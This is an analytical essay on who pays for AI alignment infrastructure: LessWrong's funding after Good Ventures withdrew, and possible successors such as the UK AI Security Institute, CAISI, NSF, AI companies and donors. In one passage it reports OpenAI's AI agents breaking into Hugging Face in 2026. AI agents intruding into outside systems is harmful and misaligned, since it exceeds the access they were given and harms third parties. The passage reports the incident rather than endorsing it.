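Running LessWrong costs a little over $1 million a year, most of it for staff. Lightcone's 2025 budget included $120,000 for hosting and software and $1.4 million for six core staff, and Habryka guessed that 65% of their work would go into the site. He calculates that advertising would bring in only about $40,000 a year.

Some users think $2 million a year is too much to raise for a web forum. One donor, who gave $200, called it unreasonable. Habryka replied that the original LessWrong had moderators, working servers and people to fix bugs, but still declined because nobody kept improving it, for example by making it work well on phones. He expects that the present site would die within three or four years if development slowed in the same way.

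One precedent isn't much evidence. Eli Rose, who had worked on some of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, guessed that the value of extra money falls off faster at LessWrong than at many other grantees, since its users write most of the content. But even basic upkeep is getting harder. New content more than tripled in 2025, much of it AI-generated text that broke the site's rules, and Lightcone had to rebuild its moderation tools to keep up.

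### How the money stopped

Lightcone had three large funders in 2022. The first was the FTX Future Fund, which disappeared when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. Lightcone returned about half of what the fund had given it and spent another 15% on lawyers. The second was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes the money of the investor Jaan Tallinn.

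The third funder was Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* records $4.5 million over two years from September 2022. That is $2.25 million a year, or 28% of the roughly $8 million a year Lightcone was then spending, which fits Habryka's very rough estimate that each of the three funders supplied a third. *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records another $2.96 million over two years. By then Lightcone was cutting its spending to about $3 million a year, so the new grants would have covered about half.

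Good Ventures' money stopped in two steps. In 2023 Open Philanthropy decided to fund only Lightcone's work on LessWrong and its exploratory work on new projects, and included a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else. In the comments on *Linkpost An update from Good Ventures*, Habryka wrote that this news came unexpectedly after six months of delays, before Lightcone had explained its plans. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several fields, including the building of the "rationality community" around LessWrong, and ended its support for the site too.

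Good Ventures told the affected grantees before it announced this, but didn't say in its statement how long before. Neither the statement nor Habryka's appeal mentions an exit grant for LessWrong itself. The 2023 grants were meant to last two years, which should have eased the loss of funding, but by late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank, less than a month's spending.

### Two accounts of the reason

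Good Ventures said it had expanded into too many areas for its leaders to follow properly. The fields it was leaving made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. Good Ventures apologised, said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and hoped other donors would step in.

Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Good Ventures, gave a more personal explanation, writing that he felt responsible for what his money supported and was tired of discovering that he had paid to give a platform to people he loathed. He also disliked the rationalist habit of judging ideas separately from the people who hold them, which he thought made room for fringe opinions. He could not get to know every grantee, so he preferred to stop funding whole areas, even if that meant losing some good projects.

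Habryka called this a blacklist of methods and associations rather than a choice of priorities. In a podcast interview, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he said Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation, and that Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided, and they had invited Open Philanthropy to respond.

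The two accounts differ mainly over how much reputation mattered. Neither man said LessWrong had failed at its job, so better results would probably not have saved the grant. The funding might have ended even without Moskovitz's decision, because Rose says Open Philanthropy had not yet decided whether to renew the grant, or for how much.

The cuts also made it harder to find other donors. Lightcone had built software that helps several donors divide money between projects, and had started a grants programme, Lightspeed Grants, to attract more donors. Habryka largely stopped this work after the 2023 cut, though he accepted that Tallinn was perhaps better placed to pay for it. Moskovitz, who also wanted more donors in the field, said he regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility.

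In October 2025 Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, announced that Good Ventures would again consider funding some of the work it had dropped, such as research on whether AI systems deserve moral concern. Lightcone said in its next fundraising appeal that it still appeared to be excluded.

### What readers gave

Lightcone had already survived 2023 partly on two gifts of $1 million each, from the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. It then asked its readers for donations.

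| | Winter 2024–25 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to avoid closure or very deep cuts | $2 million | $1.4 million |
| Target | $3 million | $2 million, ideally $3 million |
| Raised | just over $2.1 million | at least $1.46 million |

The last figure comes from Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, an undated page on one donation website, so the total may be higher. Both campaigns raised enough for Lightcone to continue, but the first fell well short of its target.

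Habryka's closing update on the first campaign doesn't break down the gifts by size. Donors who commented on it mentioned sums from $10 to $10,000, and one opened the campaign with $150,000, about 7% of the total. The campaign must have relied heavily on large gifts. At $87 each, the average in the Allen Telescope Array's appeal, raising $2 million would take about 23,000 donors, and LessWrong has only about 10,000 active logged-in users a month.

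Large donors can easily change how much they give for reasons that have little to do with how well the forums are working. One who had given $100,000 the year before called LessWrong great but declined to give again in the second campaign because Lightcone's newer projects seemed less worthwhile. A couple doubled their gift to $100,000, mostly because less of their wealth was tied up in private companies. Donors may also be backing Habryka personally. *My 2025 donations so far* (2025) explains a $100,000 gift largely by respect for his thinking and judgment, and a new director would not inherit that respect.

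Lightcone received and spent about $3.1 million in donations in 2025. Grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, a smaller grantmaker, made up part of what the first campaign hadn't covered, but Habryka doesn't expect the EA Infrastructure Fund to give again. SFF offered to add 12.5% to gifts in the second campaign, up to $325,000. The rate would have been 25%, but Tallinn had helped pay for Lightcone's settlement with FTX's creditors, and SFF's grants to Lightcone are smaller until that advance is made up. About half of SFF's advisers also can't recommend Lightcone because of conflicts of interest, often friendships with its staff. Such conflicts are hard to avoid in a small field, where the people who know a resource best often know its staff too.

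### A conference centre attached to a forum

Nearly half of the $3.1 million went to Lighthaven, Lightcone's conference centre in Berkeley, rather than to the websites. Lightcone had bought the site, a hotel, for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it. Lightcone pays $1 million a year in interest.

| Use of donations in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.7 million |
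| Lighthaven's deficit for the year | $0.4 million |
| Lighthaven's interest payment postponed from 2024 | $1.0 million |

Lighthaven took in $3.2 million in 2025, well above the $2.6 million Habryka had forecast, but it cost $3.6 million. If it made a profit, it could provide LessWrong with some income every year that didn't depend on donations. That will be difficult in the short run, because MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers that supplied about $1.2 million of the centre's income in 2025, was moving its next summer programme elsewhere. Lightcone still expected slightly higher income in 2026.

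For now, Lighthaven puts the forums at risk. LessWrong has no mortgage, but if Lightcone failed to pay the interest on Lighthaven's, it could go bankrupt, which could disrupt both websites. Donors can't avoid this by giving only to LessWrong, because the same staff work on everything and Habryka says he can't separate the budgets. One commenter wanted Lightcone to split into two or three organisations, but mainly so they could support Lighthaven without paying for LessWrong.

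### Who would look after the sites

No single funder has replaced Good Ventures. Readers, SFF and Lighthaven's customers share the running costs, and none has promised to pay for more than the current year. Habryka wouldn't want AI companies and their current employees to supply more than about 40% of the money, which limits how much he can rely on the richest donors close to the field.

Lightcone Infrastructure decides what happens to the sites. In an earlier appeal, it said it was becoming an independent nonprofit after years as part of the Center for Applied Rationality. That appeal raised $82,005 of its $1 million goal. Donors have no vote, though they can get T-shirts, plaques and rooms named after them. Lightcone is therefore freer than ORCID, whose members elect the board, but its donors have less reason to keep giving.

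Access has remained free and without advertising, although nobody outside Lightcone has a duty to keep it that way. If Lightcone closed, Habryka planned to sell Lighthaven and make sure LessWrong's content ended up "in a fine place", but he named no recipient. A successor could start from LessWrong's public code. The people who run the Effective Altruism Forum should be familiar with that code, because Lightcone also wrote much of the code behind their site. Any successor would still have to recruit moderators whom researchers trust and get permission to take over private messages and unpublished drafts.

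### Asking again every year

Readers' gifts are therefore more like bridge funding than a replacement for the main funder. They have worked twice, but Lightcone began both campaigns with less than a month's money. Five-year pledges, like those arXiv got from many of its members, would give Lightcone more security.

The direct cost of fundraising is probably modest. A core employee costs Lightcone about $233,000 a year, including office space and taxes, so two of them working on a campaign for two months would cost about $78,000, or 4% of $2 million. But Habryka, who writes the appeals and answers donors' questions, is also the director. His second appeal ran to almost 15,000 words, and he had not set up an easier way for small British donors to get tax relief because it would have taken him more than 40 hours.

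The uncertainty has probably harmed Lightcone more than the campaigns have. In 2024 Lightcone paid its staff half their usual salaries on average for six to eight months, and Habryka took no salary. He warned that he would eventually lose staff if this continued. Lightcone also did little work in 2025 on tools for other donors, largely because it couldn't afford to.

Good Ventures could have reduced this uncertainty by making its last grant large enough for LessWrong to plan ahead. A term fund of about $8 million would cover the site's current costs for ten years, again assuming a 5% return after inflation. Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone in 2022 and 2023 came to nearly that much. But such a fund would not have satisfied Moskovitz, because his money would have supported the platform for another ten years with no say in how Lightcone ran it. Matching new multi-year pledges might have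 suited him better, since it would have cost less and ended sooner.

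## Public bodies and donors that could take over alignment infrastructure

Good Ventures hoped that other donors would replace it at LessWrong, and the private donors who rescued Inspect Evals hoped that a larger funder would follow them. The three staff positions that Inspect Evals wanted would cost about $490,000 a year, and LessWrong costs a little over $1 million. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that lets researchers study the inside of large AI models, costs roughly $2.3 million. The total is less than $4 million a year, which several public bodies and donors could easily afford. Whether any of them would pay depends less on the amount than on what it is allowed to fund, how long it can commit and how fast it can decide.

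### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute's budget is planned further ahead than those of most public bodies that work on AI. DSIT (2025), its parent department, planned £66 million for the year to March 2026 and £60 million for each of the next four years. DSIT calls such figures a guide, and based these on maintaining the institute's current operations. With inflation at 2%, the last £60 million would buy about 6% less than the first, so a new duty, such as maintaining a foundation's testing software, would have had to displace existing work.

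HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) has since announced another £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards, but not how many years the money covers. If it covers the three financial years to March 2030, the institute's budget will rise by two-thirds, to £100 million a year.

The institute's workload is also growing. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) commits it to publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offers its expertise to other countries and its evaluations to AI companies. Maintaining shared tools will have to compete with these commitments.

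The UK AI Security Institute's grants mostly pay for new research. Its largest programme, the Alignment Project, pools money from governments, companies and donors. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applicants competed for the first 60 grants, which averaged about £450,000. The institute describes three of the winning projects, and none is about maintaining something that researchers already use. They cover an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect, the economics of rules for AI, and more predictable training.

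The UK AI Security Institute said that applications for a second round would open in the summer. It later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it still expects to run other academic grants.

The institute can decide quickly on grants from a smaller programme, the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offers up to £200,000 per grant. Under the timetable in UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, a decision takes eight to ten weeks from the first form. But the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee reports on its milestones, so a small nonprofit needs enough cash to pay its programmers in the meantime. Applicants also have to propose research that would not happen without the grant, a condition that a new test would meet more easily than repairs to an old one.

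The institute has paid for the upkeep of Inspect Evals under contract, but the autumn 2025 contract lasted only three months. The three posts would cost 0.6% of a £60 million budget, so the institute could afford a longer contract.

### The US testing centre

The institute's US counterpart began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It tests AI models and develops standards, but it has much less money than the British institute. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the center's funding for the 2026 financial year at about $15 million, including part of a loan from a government technology fund.

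*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise CAISI's regular funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, but Congress had not finished work on that budget as of June. A House discussion draft would authorise far more, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money.

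| CAISI's budget | Per year |
|---|---|
| Funding in 2026, including the loan | $15 million |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal centre | $26 million |
| Government request for 2027 | $28 million |
| IFP's estimate for all the centre's tasks | $84 million |
| House discussion draft, 2027–2029 | $100 million |

IFP is campaigning for a bigger CAISI budget, so it has some reason to estimate high. Its $84 million estimate mostly covers the government's own tasks, such as testing foreign models and briefing officials, and includes only a modest sum for outside contracts and grants. Even a fully funded CAISI might therefore have little money for other people's software.

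CAISI's leadership is also unsettled. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. By November, CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A foundation that wants its tests to stay open would need a firm written promise from a successor like CAISI, and someone there who is able to keep it.

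Two bills might make CAISI a safer choice. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June that would establish the centre in law. That would make it harder for a commerce secretary to change the centre's purpose, as one did in 2025. The other bill, the EPIC Act, would create a nonprofit through which donors and companies could support CAISI's parent agency, NIST. A foundation could then share the cost of a tool with the government, but IFP cautions that the bill may not pass.

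### Regulators

A regulator needs tests to check whether companies follow its rules, so it has a lasting reason to pay for testing software. Three proposals in Congress would create a federal regulator for advanced AI, but none is law.

The European Union already has such a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models. So far, donors such as Founders Pledge have paid for some of the tests that European regulators need. A regulator has less reason to budget for tests when donors pay for them. It may also want to keep its best tests secret, which would make it a poor custodian of a collection that researchers share.

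### What the National Science Foundation pays for

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, already supports one piece of alignment infrastructure. The National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern University, runs large open models on chips that many researchers can use at once, so a university doesn't need its own. Researchers send the service code that reads or changes the numbers inside a model while it runs. The project also provides free software and training.

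NSF's award of about $9 million runs from May 2024 to 30 April 2028. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* shows that NSF is committing the money in stages, with $1.6 million at the start and a total of $6.19 million by August 2025. It is unclear whether NSF will renew the award.

A new funder would also have to secure computing power for the Fabric. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, the Fabric relies on a computing cluster in Illinois and on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing, data and models from government agencies and companies.

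NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 and has supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. That September, NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a permanent operations centre, with $35 million over five years, as Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) reports.

NSF's award for operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is one of the few in the field that pay for operations instead of research. It provides $7 million a year for coordination, user support and a shared website. The funding is not permanent, because NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) requires a performance review after two years and allows for renewal for another five. Throughout, the money depends on NAIRR's priorities and on available funds.

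The terms also bar the centre from spending the money on research projects or on the main computers that researchers use. NAIRR defines resources broadly enough to include testing software and datasets, and nonprofits can contribute them. So a foundation could probably offer its testing software to researchers through NAIRR, but it would still need someone to pay the programmers.

NSF is slower than the UK institute. It invited proposals for the operations centre in September 2025, accepted them until February 2026 and announced the award in September 2026, eight months after the pilot was originally due to end. The pilot kept running in the meantime, but a small nonprofit with one month of reserves could not wait a year for a decision.

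NSF can also decline to renew a grant. In 2020 it chose AI2ES, an institute for AI in weather forecasting involving seven universities, as one of its first seven national AI institutes, and gave it about $20 million over five years. FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* reports that NSF did not fund a second five years. The institute's director, Amy McGovern, said the decision "destroys AI2ES", although the institute had an extra year to spend the rest of the grant.

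NSF gave no specific reason. It said that several early institutes had reached the end of their planned awards and that more awards were possible if Congress provided the money. By then the programme had grown to 29 institutes. A public funder can therefore stay committed to a field and still stop funding a resource within it, just as a foundation can. The Fabric will face the same kind of decision in 2028.

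### What AI companies offer

AI companies have the most obvious interest in good testing software, and they already give money and services to outside research. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business all support the Alignment Project. The institute selects the grantees with expert reviewers, so a company can't easily withdraw its share from one whose results it dislikes. That makes this money safer than a yearly payment from Anthropic to Petri's maintainers would be.

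Companies give much of their support in kind. The British government expects up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. NAIRR's company partners contribute computing and software. Credits would help the maintainers of Inspect Evals, who have sometimes run only part of a test to save money. But credits can't pay a programmer's salary, and each company's credits are good only for its own products.

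Companies could also share costs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. If four companies split the $490,000 a year for Inspect Evals, each would pay about $122,000, and any one of them could leave without closing the project. But the companies might all dislike the same test, so the maintainers would still need either some income from outside the industry or enough money in advance to be able to publish unwelcome results.

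### The case for donors

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, argues that donors are well placed to pay for safeguards on AI because governments move more slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He also says that government AI institutes have had trouble keeping staff. He thinks donors can build up expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and regulators can later hire the people who have it.

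His best example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. OpenAI asked two nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR, to help investigate. Coefficient had granted Redwood $36 million in November 2025, and Berger says Redwood would not exist without donors. One Redwood researcher and two from METR spent six days at OpenAI, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

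The example supports his claim about speed, since the experts were already in place when OpenAI needed them. It is weaker evidence that donors will pay for upkeep, because Redwood is a research group and its grant was for new work. Donors can also withdraw funding quickly, as Coefficient's main donor, Good Ventures, did with LessWrong.

Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, more than twice what it gave in 2025. About half of this is a $1 billion gift to global health charities, which Coefficient describes as a one-off, so the total is a poor guide to future funding for AI work. According to Stanford PACS, Coefficient directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than the couple behind Good Ventures. This matters more for LessWrong, because those donors could support resources that Good Ventures has ruled out.

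Much more philanthropic money may become available. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $220 billion, and that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. Counting these and gifts from Anthropic's employees, Ransohoff expects about $370 billion in charitable assets. The amount available each year depends on how fast the owners give it away.

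| Share given away each year | Yearly giving |
|---|---|
| 10%, Ransohoff's assumption | $37 billion |
| 5%, the minimum for US private foundations | $18.5 billion |
| 1.5%, a typical rate among wealthy people | $5.6 billion |

The lowest rate comes from Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, who debated the forecast with Berger in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Reich worries that donors will take their tax relief and leave the money in charitable accounts that have no deadline for spending it. Berger replied that such accounts pay out much faster on average than private foundations, though he agreed that the size and timing of the new giving were very uncertain. Donors' record on past promises gives some support to Reich's worry. Two advisers to technology donors wrote in Fortune (2026) that follow-through on the Giving Pledge, a public promise by some of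 the world's richest people to give away most of their wealth, "looks underwhelming".

This disagreement matters little for alignment infrastructure, because even $5.6 billion is more than a thousand times what the Fabric, LessWrong and Inspect Evals need together. There would still be enough money if the forecast were far too high, provided a few donors wanted to spend it on servers and repairs.

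Reich also argues that even the richest donor can't fund a successful programme for everyone indefinitely, so the market or, more likely, government must eventually take it over. This is convincing for schools or vaccines, which cost more as they reach more people. It is less convincing for testing software, because one copy of the code can serve a whole research field, and a single donor could fund it for decades.

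### When AI shares fall

TNW objects that much of this new money would come from shares in the companies being examined. If those shares fell, the budget for checking AI systems would shrink. The need for checks would grow at the same time if the shares fell because of an accident caused by an AI system, but probably not if investors were only worried about debt. In both cases the maintainers would still need their salaries.

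Lightcone's losses when FTX collapsed show how serious this can be. The sharp fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 has not yet tested the objection properly, because Coefficient's money still comes mostly from a fortune made at Facebook and the expected wave of giving depended on Anthropic and OpenAI first going public. Foundations also tend to set their budgets months ahead. Their 2027 grants will be better evidence, particularly if they cut support for AI evaluators more than support for other causes.

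Donors can remove much of the risk by giving early. Suppose a donor promises a testing project 10,000 shares a year, worth $100 each at the time of the first gift. If the price then falls by 40%, the second gift is worth $600,000 instead of $1 million, and the project has to lay off staff. If the donor instead gives 50,000 shares at the start and the project sells them the same day, it has $5 million and a later fall costs it nothing. But a donor who expects the shares to rise will want to wait.

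Selling the shares doesn't settle the question of influence. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and its Facebook money supports that claim for now. The claim will be harder to defend if Anthropic's staff become its main donors. Public money would help balance their donations, but it has its own risks. Governments gave OBIS a mandate without a budget, for example.

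### Absent, slow or tied to projects

Some possible successors don't exist yet. Congress has not created a federal AI regulator or the nonprofit that would let donors support NIST. No public body has a clear duty to keep alignment researchers' shared resources running, and none has a mandate that covers a discussion site such as LessWrong.

NSF and CAISI could take over alignment infrastructure, but both are slow. NSF needs about a year to make a large award, and CAISI has to wait for Congress to settle its budget. A foundation that hopes to hand infrastructure to either should expect to fund it for at least another year.

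The UK institute, Coefficient and the AI companies can act within months, but they mostly fund projects. The institute is the closest to a real successor, because it has already paid to maintain Inspect Evals and is about to receive another £120 million. To become one, it would have to offer multi-year contracts.

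## Which way of handing over suits which alignment resource

Several public bodies and donors could pay for alignment infrastructure, but a successor that would look after a discussion site well might ruin a collection of secret tests. The twelve resources below have had very different successors. This is how they stood in late 2026:

| Resource | Who pays the running costs | Who decides | Who owns the code, data and name | Who keeps access open | What happens if the successor fails |
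|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCID | Member organisations | A board that members elect | ORCID, with open code | ORCID | Outsiders hold the code and public records |
| Sloan Digital Sky Survey | Universities, foundations and the NSF | The universities' consortium and a members' council | The consortium, with free public data | The consortium, after about a year | Nobody has promised to fund the archive |
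| CGIAR | Mostly governments | The institutes, a common board and donors who earmark | The institutes | A treaty covers the seeds | Other donors could fund a smaller programme |
| OBIS | UNESCO, Flanders and short projects | Managers of the data centres, then governments | UNESCO's ocean commission | The commission | GBIF and Amazon hold copies |
| arXiv | Donors, members and grants | A board that Cornell and Simons appoint | The new nonprofit | The new nonprofit | Outside archives hold the papers |
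| Encyclopedia of Life | The Smithsonian | The Smithsonian | Unclear | The Smithsonian | Unclear |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | Stanford, an endowment and readers | Editors who report to Stanford | Stanford and the authors | The editors | Libraries may put their copies online |
| Broad Institute | Mostly grants, with 6% from its endowment | Its own board | The institute | The institute | The endowment would buy time |
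| Allen Telescope Array | Private donors | The SETI Institute | The SETI Institute | The SETI Institute | A bequest could cover a gap |
| Petri | Unclear | Meridian Labs | Meridian Labs, with open code | Anyone can copy the code | UK institute staff know the software |
| Inspect Evals | Unclear | Generality Labs | The code is open | Anyone can copy the code | Another group could continue from the code |
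| LessWrong | Readers, larger donors and a conference centre | Lightcone | Lightcone, with public code | Lightcone, by choice | Lightcone would look for a home for the posts |

Comparing the twelve resources can suggest why some have a steady income while others depend on one grant after another. It can't show why some resources close for good, because none of the twelve has.

### Why some handoffs were more secure

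ORCID and the sky survey leave most of what they produce open but give paying members something nobody else gets, and those members have kept paying for years. arXiv and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy could offer paying libraries little except thanks, and both still rely on foundations or a university.

It also helps if the payer already uses the resource. UNESCO's ocean commission agreed that OBIS was valuable but could carry on without it, and gave it almost no money. The US Air Force helped to reopen the Allen Telescope Array, which was used to search for extraterrestrials, because it wanted to track satellites. CGIAR is a partial exception. Rich governments paid for research that mainly helped farmers in other countries, but their aid agencies already had budgets for farming.

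The faster a resource goes out of date, the less time it can go without funding while a successor is found. Star maps and philosophy encyclopedia entries stay useful through a year without money, but software for testing AI models starts to fail when the next models appear. Permanent funding is also harder to justify for a resource that goes out of date quickly.

Neutrality matters much more for some resources, such as safety tests, than for others, such as ORCID identifiers for researchers. People may well doubt a safety test that the tested company paid for, but publishers have helped to pay for ORCID without making people doubt its identifiers.

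The founders of the more secure resources also tended to stay longer. Sloan funded the sky survey for some thirty years, and Ford and Rockefeller kept supporting CGIAR after governments joined. This may be partly because foundations stay with projects that are doing well. But OBIS was also doing well scientifically when Sloan left it on schedule, before its successor had a budget.

Of these features, the payer's own need for the resource seems to best predict whether funding will continue. A foundation can also check this easily in advance by asking what the proposed successor would have to build or buy if the resource disappeared.

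### A university that froze hiring

Money is of little use to a project whose host won't let it spend the money. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied large risks to humanity, including advanced AI, began in 2005 with three years of funding. In 2018 it received £13.3 million from an Open Philanthropy donation that was then the largest in the philosophy faculty's history. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, reports that much of the money went unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to handle hiring and later froze hiring altogether.

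From 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. The institute had reached about 40 staff, but many then left and it could not replace them. The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

The rules affected shared tools as well as research posts. Ough's history of the institute, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, describes a forecasting project that FHI researchers ran early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A donor offered money to extend it worldwide, but the university found the grant too hard to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

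FHI was partly to blame. Sandberg, who worked there from its early days, admits that it put too little effort into its relationship with the faculty. A former colleague wrote on an online forum that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The university has said little except that it regularly reviews how it organises research. In 2023 the university suspended the institute's director, Nick Bostrom, while it investigated a racist email from 1996. The investigation ended in his favour, and Bostrom says the university told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure.

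FHI's leaders considered moving to the physics faculty or leaving Oxford, but the staff valued the university's name. Bostrom now wishes he had closed the institute in 2019 or 2020. arXiv did better by preparing to leave while its host was still willing to help.

FHI is only one case, and it was a research group rather than a database. The Global Priorities Institute, another unconventional institute in the same faculty, stayed open after FHI closed. Ough describes it as easier for academics to understand, which suggests that a university host is riskier for work that differs from what the surrounding department does. Much alignment infrastructure would differ in this way.

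### Matching routes to resources

| Alignment resource | Best route | Worst route |
|---|---|---|
| Testing software | Contract with a government testing body | University host |
| Secret test sets | Term fund at an independent nonprofit | Company membership |
| Computing access to model internals | Public research funder | Perpetual endowment |
| Training programmes | Fees from employers | University host |
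| Discussion sites | Endowment | Government agency |

Government testing bodies already depend on testing software. In Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, a UK institute employee says CAISI based its version of a hacking test on the one in the public collection. Anthropic reports that the UK institute made Petri a major part of its checks on whether models would sabotage AI research. If either tool broke, these bodies would have to repair it or write their own, so paying someone to maintain it should save them money. A university would struggle to hire programmers for this work, as Cornell did for arXiv.

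The main risk of a government contract is that political support can fade. Founders Pledge warns that support for the UK institute has weakened and that a government could dismantle it quickly. However, Founders Pledge was explaining a grant to defend the UK's AI safety work, so it had a reason to stress the danger. The government has also promised the institute more money.

The companies most willing to pay for a secret test set are the ones that must not see its questions. Company members would most value seeing the questions early, but that would make the scores worthless. A term fund suits a test set because the money has to last only until models pass nearly every task. But if one nonprofit holds both the fund and the questions, outsiders have to take its scores on trust. The nonprofit could reduce this problem by letting a government institute rerun a sample of the tests and by publishing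 questions when it retires them.

A service that gives researchers access to the inside of large models has to replace its chips every few years, and larger models need more of them. If those costs grow faster than investments do, no endowment will be large enough. The NSF already pays for the National Deep Inference Fabric, so a public research funder is the natural choice. If the NSF doesn't renew its award in 2028, the Fabric could copy the sky survey by selling universities shares in a five-year phase. Each share would cover a fixed amount of computing time, and researchers elsewhere could use whatever time was left.

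Training programmes can offer employers people to hire. Company funding also does less harm to a training programme than to a test, because the programme doesn't judge the company's products. A university host is the riskiest route, since a hiring freeze can end a programme even when it has donors. FHI's two-year scheme for young researchers could take no new scholars once a hiring freeze began.

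Employers' fees may not cover the cost, however. If a programme spends $40,000 on each trainee and one in three joins a paying employer, each hire has to bring in $120,000 for the programme to break even. The programme would also have a reason to prefer trainees who want to work for AI companies over those heading for universities or small nonprofits. Donors could pay for the trainees heading for universities and small nonprofits, which would cost them less than funding every place.

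Discussion sites resemble the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy in that volunteers write most of the content, old pages stay useful, and charging readers would probably drive writers away. An endowment therefore suits them. At a 4% payout, LessWrong would need an endowment of a little over $25 million. Government funding would be the worst choice, because moderators paid by the government would have to decide what to do with posts attacking its AI policy.

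A donor might object to being responsible for whatever appears on the site, as Dustin Moskovitz did, and an endowment would make that responsibility permanent. It may also be hard to find another donor with enough money. A donor who gave $50,000 through Manifund wrote that Lightcone has more trouble than most in getting money from the field's usual funders. A ten-year fund would be easier to raise.

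### When companies pay for their own tests

If AI companies paid membership fees for testing software, they would be funding the maintainers whose tests evaluate them. The maintainers might soften a test to keep a company's fee, even if no company threatened to leave after a bad result.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this can matter. Industrial plants there had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors, and some audits sold for less than it cost to take the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the rules for half of 473 plants, which they chose at random:

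- The regulator assigned each plant an auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Each reading had a 20% chance of a check by an independent agency.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the checks.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit reports falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. The new rules cut false reports by 80%, and the audited plants then polluted less. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

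The experiment made all its changes at once, so it can't show whether pooled money would have worked without the checks. A foundation that sets up a pool for AI testing should therefore pay for checks too. Checking open software is fairly simple, because another group can run the same test on the same model and compare the scores.

The Health Effects Institute in Boston has used mixed funding since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry had distrusted each other's research on exhaust fumes in the 1970s, so they set up an institute that both would fund. The EPA provides half its core money, according to the agency's *Grantee Research Project Results*, and car and engine makers supply most of the rest. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, explains how the institute limits sponsors' influence. Sponsors help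 set its priorities every five years but have no part in choosing, overseeing or reviewing studies. A board acceptable to both sides appoints one committee to choose the research and another to review it. The institute publishes every result and takes no position on policy.

The Health Effects Institute's *Energy Research Program* (2025) credits joint funding with ensuring independence, but the separate committees probably matter as much. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by Congress's auditor, reported that EPA and industry officials both considered the work credible and objective. That is a good sign, since the two sides had opposite interests, though both also funded the institute.

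An AI version would be harder to start. The Clean Air Act already required car makers to test the health effects of their emissions, so they had to pay for research anyway. Congress has not yet imposed a similar duty on AI companies. The government would also have to fund its half every year.

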